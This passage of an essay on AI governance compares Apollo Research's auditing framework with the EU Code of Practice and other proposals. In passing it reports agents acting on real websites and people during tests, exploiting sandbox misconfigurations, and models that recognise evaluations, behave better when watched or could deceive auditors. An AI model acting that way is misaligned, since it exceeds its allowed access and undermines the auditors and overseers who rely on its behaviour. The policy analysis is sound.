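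But the items on this list are only examples. A company chooses its own trigger points and has to justify them in its safety framework, the document that explains how it will manage risk. It could therefore choose dates and amounts of computation and leave out affordances, if it can justify that choice. The evaluations at these points are "lighter-touch" and may be automated. The company has to carry out a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market, and again later under certain conditions.

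Appendix 1.3 of the Code sorts the sources of systemic risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances, which are all central terms in the framework. The Code's recitals also call for scrutiny in proportion to systemic risk. This is a broader standard than Apollo's, since risk also depends on how severe the harm would be and how well the safeguards work. The drawback is that someone has to estimate the risk before knowing how much scrutiny the model needs, and under the Code the company makes most of that estimate itself.

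| | Apollo's framework | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI systems, including prompts and databases | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Wider access | Audit every proposal | One possible trigger for a lighter evaluation |
| Level of scrutiny | Rises with capability and access | Proportionate to systemic risk |
| Outside checks | External auditors, chosen by regulators | Independent external evaluators, with exceptions (Appendix 3.5) |
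| Large training runs | Registration and approval in advance | No approval in advance |
| Legal force | Auditors need legal backing | Voluntary |

The difference between models and systems is smaller than it looks in the table. Samwald and colleagues say that the chapter does not regulate AI systems, but they expect companies to take into account the system architecture and other software that a model will foreseeably be used with. For example, if a company plans to give its model a browser, the model's risk assessment should include the browser.

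The framework and the Code differ much more over who makes the final decision. The framework gives it to a public institution, while under the Code a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and commits to continue development only if the model meets them. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of confirming it, so the regulator can see the criteria, but the company does not need approval before it starts training.

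The Code also has limited legal force, since signing it is voluntary and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way for companies to demonstrate compliance. The 21 companies listed as full signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. Companies that do not sign must still comply with the Act, but can demonstrate this by other means.

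The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so in late 2026 it can take action over new models. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives 2027 as the date for models that were already on the market. The Commission enforces the Act itself, so a company that never uses affordances as a trigger breaks no law if it meets the Act's requirements in another way.

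### Did the framework influence the Code?

The framework could have influenced the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Apollo took part in the drafting, and Markus Anderljung, who had commented on the framework, was a vice-chair of the working group on governance. But hundreds of other people also took part. By the time of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the consultation had attracted nearly 430 submissions, and the chairs said that they had also drawn on the research literature and on international approaches. The drafters therefore had opportunities to learn about the framework, but this doesn't show that any clause came from it.

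The AI Act is a more direct source for much of the Code's content. Samwald and colleagues name Recital 110 of the Act as part of the legal basis for the commitment on identifying risks. According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, and depend on its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and whether users can remove its guardrails. The Code's drafters could have derived most of its treatment of affordances from this passage without knowing of Apollo's work. The first draft already called for measures that distinguished between deployment contexts and between distribution methods, such as open release.

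The shared vocabulary is also weak evidence of influence. The psychologist James Gibson coined "affordance" decades before Apollo existed, and designers and computer scientists have long used it. The idea of retesting a model when it gains new tools appears in an earlier paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The AI Act became law after Apollo published its framework, so the dates don't rule out an influence on the Act. Comparing Apollo's submissions with successive drafts of the Act would test this much better than looking for similarities in the finished texts.

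## Where other approaches disagree

Few critics have addressed the framework directly. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) cites it among several works on auditing AI for safety and finds such activity encouraging, but argues for a standing body to set audit standards, and the framework has no such body. Most other disagreement comes from writers on auditing in general, or on what an AI law should target, who do not mention Apollo's framework.

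### What to regulate

Sharkey and colleagues would have regulators scrutinize an AI system based on what it can do and what it has access to. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would start with the company. For example, a law might apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Their main example of the wrong approach is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it in 2024, OpenAI released o1, which performs better with more computation to think about a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

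The framework avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on a single compute threshold. But Ball and Ramakrishnan also object to using dangerous capabilities as the trigger, because a law that applies only to developers whose models have dangerous properties gives developers a reason not to look for those properties. Apollo would answer that outside auditors should look for them. But someone has to decide which companies must admit auditors before anyone knows what those companies' systems can do, and spending is a more practical basis for that decision than an untested capability.

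Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that a law can define a "new" model, since developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold existing ones. They think it makes little sense to require significant disclosures after every minor tweak. This is a problem for Apollo, which wants an audit of every proposed change in access and a renewed audit when prompts or databases change. A company that changed the tools or prompts of ten products once a week would need 520 audits a year. Most of these could presumably be quick, since scrutiny is supposed to be proportional. But Sharkey and colleagues list risk assessments, scenario planning and evaluations without specifying which changes could skip them. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that companies could report at regular intervals, and in between only when they make a major decision likely to add substantial capability or risk.

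They acknowledge that their approach also has a gap. If dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, a law based on spending would miss a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, which a rule based on capability would cover. The two approaches can be combined. Spending could determine which companies the law covers, and changes in capability and access could determine when auditors examine them.

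Ball and Ramakrishnan co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Stix and Pistillo of Apollo, among others, though co-writing it does not imply agreement with every claim in it. The paper recommends auditing a company's practices as a whole and warns against drawing conclusions about the entire organisation from tests of one component. An example from Ball and Ramakrishnan shows why. A company might have one model that is a highly capable agent but knows nothing dangerous about pathogens, and another that is much weaker but has this knowledge. Together they could pose a risk that neither poses alone. Apollo's vocabulary can describe this by treating one model as an affordance of the other, but an auditor who has seen only one of them would not know to do so.

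*Frontier AI Auditing* also handles constant change better. Each audit finding would include the conditions under which it holds and expire automatically when they no longer do. Major changes would trigger a review, and automated monitoring would track minor ones.

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose the Agentic Risk and Capability framework for organisations that build or use AI agents. It groups risks by action, such as running code or making payments, rather than by tool. They prefer this because several search tools allow much the same action, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub allows many different ones. Controls written for individual tools would also go out of date quickly. Read literally, Apollo's rule would require an audit when a company replaced one search tool with an equivalent.

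But the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the two frameworks use the same words for different things:

| | Apollo | Khoo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The language model and its instructions | Parts of the AI system | Affordances |
| A web browser | Affordance | Affordance |
| Browsing, with the browser connected | Contextual capability | Capability |
| Browsing, before anyone connects the browser | Absolute capability | Not yet a capability |

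Khoo and colleagues define capabilities as actions that a system can carry out with the tools and resources it has, so their definition already includes access. They have no term for what the same model could do if someone later gave it a browser.

Events in 2026 support Apollo's view that access matters before release, since a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. At the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced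 models, agents with internet access acted against real people during a test. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming most of its work.

But a rule about proposals for wider access would have missed some of it too. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reports that models used accidental misconfigurations in its sandboxes (the closed environments where it tests them), although none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Access was not the only cause. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic attributed earlier and more serious incidents in its cybersecurity tests partly to poor operational security. It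 also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which are propensities in Apollo's terms.

### Whether tests can give assurance

Apollo Research presents much of the case against relying on audits in its own companion post, *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*. It concedes that audits could do more harm than good by creating false confidence. A company might use a favourable audit to hide poor safety practices, which Apollo calls "safety-washing". It might also do less safety work because it expects auditors to find any problems, or use the auditor to avoid legal liability after an accident. Apollo believes that careful communication, better methods and perhaps licensing auditors can keep these risks small. Careful communication seems the weakest remedy, since an auditor has little control over how a company advertises the result.

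Overfitting to audits is harder to prevent, and it can favour models that pass by deceiving auditors. Apollo expects broader sets of tests to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Apollo also says auditing would stop working altogether if capabilities jumped so suddenly that a system could fool every technique at once, or if models kept learning after release and changed faster than auditors could retest them.

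*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a more concrete remedy for false confidence by labelling each audit with one of four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. The paper places the best current practice at level 1, so even the best audits today would carry a warning that the company might have misled the auditors. It recommends level 2, which gives auditors more access to non-public information, as a near-term goal for leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

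*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, whose 21 authors include three from Apollo, argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model inputs and read its outputs. With access to the model's internals, they can search for harmful behaviour more efficiently, fine-tune the model and study how it arrives at an answer. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents and data about how the developer trained the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) addresses the unsettled question of how much of this an audit needs.

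Access to a model's internals matters more if the model can recognise a test. Upstox, an Indian investment platform with a news service, reported in February 2026 that an Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. Test results can mislead if a model is more suspicious of being tested during tests than in ordinary use and behaves better when it is suspicious. If it is just as suspicious in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests could still be a fair sample.

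Some evidence supports the second condition. Upstox reported that Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected it was under scrutiny. Anthropic described this effect as moderate. It argued that the effect was not hiding important problems, because the company had improved its tests and could also draw on interpretability tools and the model's behaviour in pilot deployments. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 also lists several ways of monitoring the model's everyday use inside the company.

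Evidence from real use is a sensible supplement to tests, since it doesn't depend on making a test look real. But the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes testing that indicates several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. If tests and monitoring both become less reliable, auditors will depend more on interpretability, which Apollo already considered necessary in 2023. Companies will also have more reason to limit a system's access, which can prevent harm even when nobody knows what the system is inclined to do.

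### Who audits, and with what power

Sharkey and colleagues want both internal and external auditors to have the power to audit at every stage, but they leave open who should do the auditing. To help answer that question, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied nine existing auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. These included regimes for certifying civil aircraft, checking cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, approving medical software and auditing public companies' annual reports.

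They divided auditing into three steps (developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it) and examined who carried out each one. They then ranked the regimes by the severity and uncertainty of the risks, the sensitivity of the information, the cost of verifying companies' claims, and how far a few firms dominated the market. Public bodies were generally more involved where these factors were high. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and public bodies only assess the auditors.

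From this pattern, Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in safety-critical evaluations of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private firms could carry out governance audits, security audits and black-box tests under public oversight. A large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of public employees for this. Under the proposal, governments would take a direct role in some of the work Apollo was founded to do, though they could still appoint private auditors to help.

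The evidence for this division of labour is limited. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether audits in the nine regimes worked. They assumed that a regime works well when the type of auditor suits the industry's conditions, so they may have recommended copying an arrangement that exists because of history or lobbying. They also describe their staffing estimates as rough. Still, they offer a reasoned answer to a question that Apollo left open.

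Public auditors also need the authority to get access. In September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that Anthropic had signed an agreement with the evaluation non-profit METR, one day after the *Financial Times* revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute. METR may be as competent as the Institute, but a company that can decide which evaluators see a model has considerable power over them. To prevent this, Apollo recommends that regulators choose the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies, that could withdraw accreditation.

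Auditors also gain customers when the law requires more auditing. Apollo Research acknowledged in 2023 that auditing organisations might lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation. It thought such lobbying would probably do good for the foreseeable future because AI had far too little regulation. That defence weakens as governments pass more rules.

Strict rules might also protect established AI companies from competition, a concern that *AI Regulation*, a paper from Stanford, raises about licensing. The same concern applies to Apollo's approval process, since a large company can bear the cost of applying more easily than a new company can. A high spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would spare small developers but would not stop the largest companies from influencing the rules they must follow.

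### Scope and cost

The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, objected to audits more generally in *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), published several months before the framework. It argued that relying on audits risks entrenching the industry's power and distracts from structural reforms. This objection would apply even if the tests were perfect, because an audit usually takes the company and its business model as given.

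The objection applies only partly to Apollo, which wants a public institution to be able to refuse a training run. Sharkey and colleagues also worry that private interests drive AI development with too little public accountability, and suggest considering nationalisation or international control as the technology advances. But these ideas appear in a list of research topics at the end of the paper, and the detailed recommendations are mostly about audits.

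Apollo's choice to prioritize extreme risks also leaves out harms that are already occurring. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* cites a news report on families who allege that Character.AI's chatbots behaved in a predatory way towards teenagers and ignored suicide threats. Even if the allegations are all true, such cases fall far below the thresholds people usually suggest for extreme risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks that auditors should examine. The causal framework could cover these harms with little change, since nothing in its causal chain limits it to extreme risks and it already counts the number of users as part of a system's access.

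A wider scope can be expensive, however. Texas's House Bill 1709 sought to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as employment, banking and healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its definitions were so broad that a company might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. Limiting audits to extreme risks avoids such burdens, but Apollo doesn't make that argument, because it sets costs aside.

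In its companion post, Apollo expected most companies to avoid meaningful audits if these were slow and expensive, unless the law required them. It thought extensive audits would eventually be worth paying for because AI would be used across much of the economy. That is plausible for auditing as a whole, but it doesn't show that each of the framework's recommendations is worthwhile. Registering a training run takes little effort, while delaying a useful model or withholding a scientific paper may sacrifice substantial benefits.

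The framework's drawbacks are most disputed for open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant measure is *marginal* risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models or existing technology such as web search. They found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, and identified benefits of openness, including more competition, faster scientific research and greater transparency. Apollo asks the developer to show that the risks are sufficiently small, but doesn't specify a baseline for comparison or weigh these benefits.

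Open weights also give auditors some of the access that Apollo wants for them, because anyone can study the internals of an open model without the developer's permission. Stein and colleagues advise auditors to develop their methods on open models before applying them to closed ones. Similarly, controls on publishing AI research could slow safety work if the same papers help both developers and auditors.

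Apollo's best reply is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company can still restrict access to a closed model. Models have also become much more capable since 2024, so a finding from that year that evidence of marginal risk was lacking is little reassurance about a model released now. This supports testing the most capable models thoroughly before publishing their weights, but not a general presumption against publishing the weights of weaker ones.

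Apollo Research assumes that only a handful of organisations can build the most powerful systems, and expects auditing to become much harder if many people can train or strongly modify their own. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous capabilities spread that widely, strict controls on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They would instead invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly by using the most advanced models for defence. Apollo's framework would be of little use in that situation, because it works by controlling what developers build and what access they grant.
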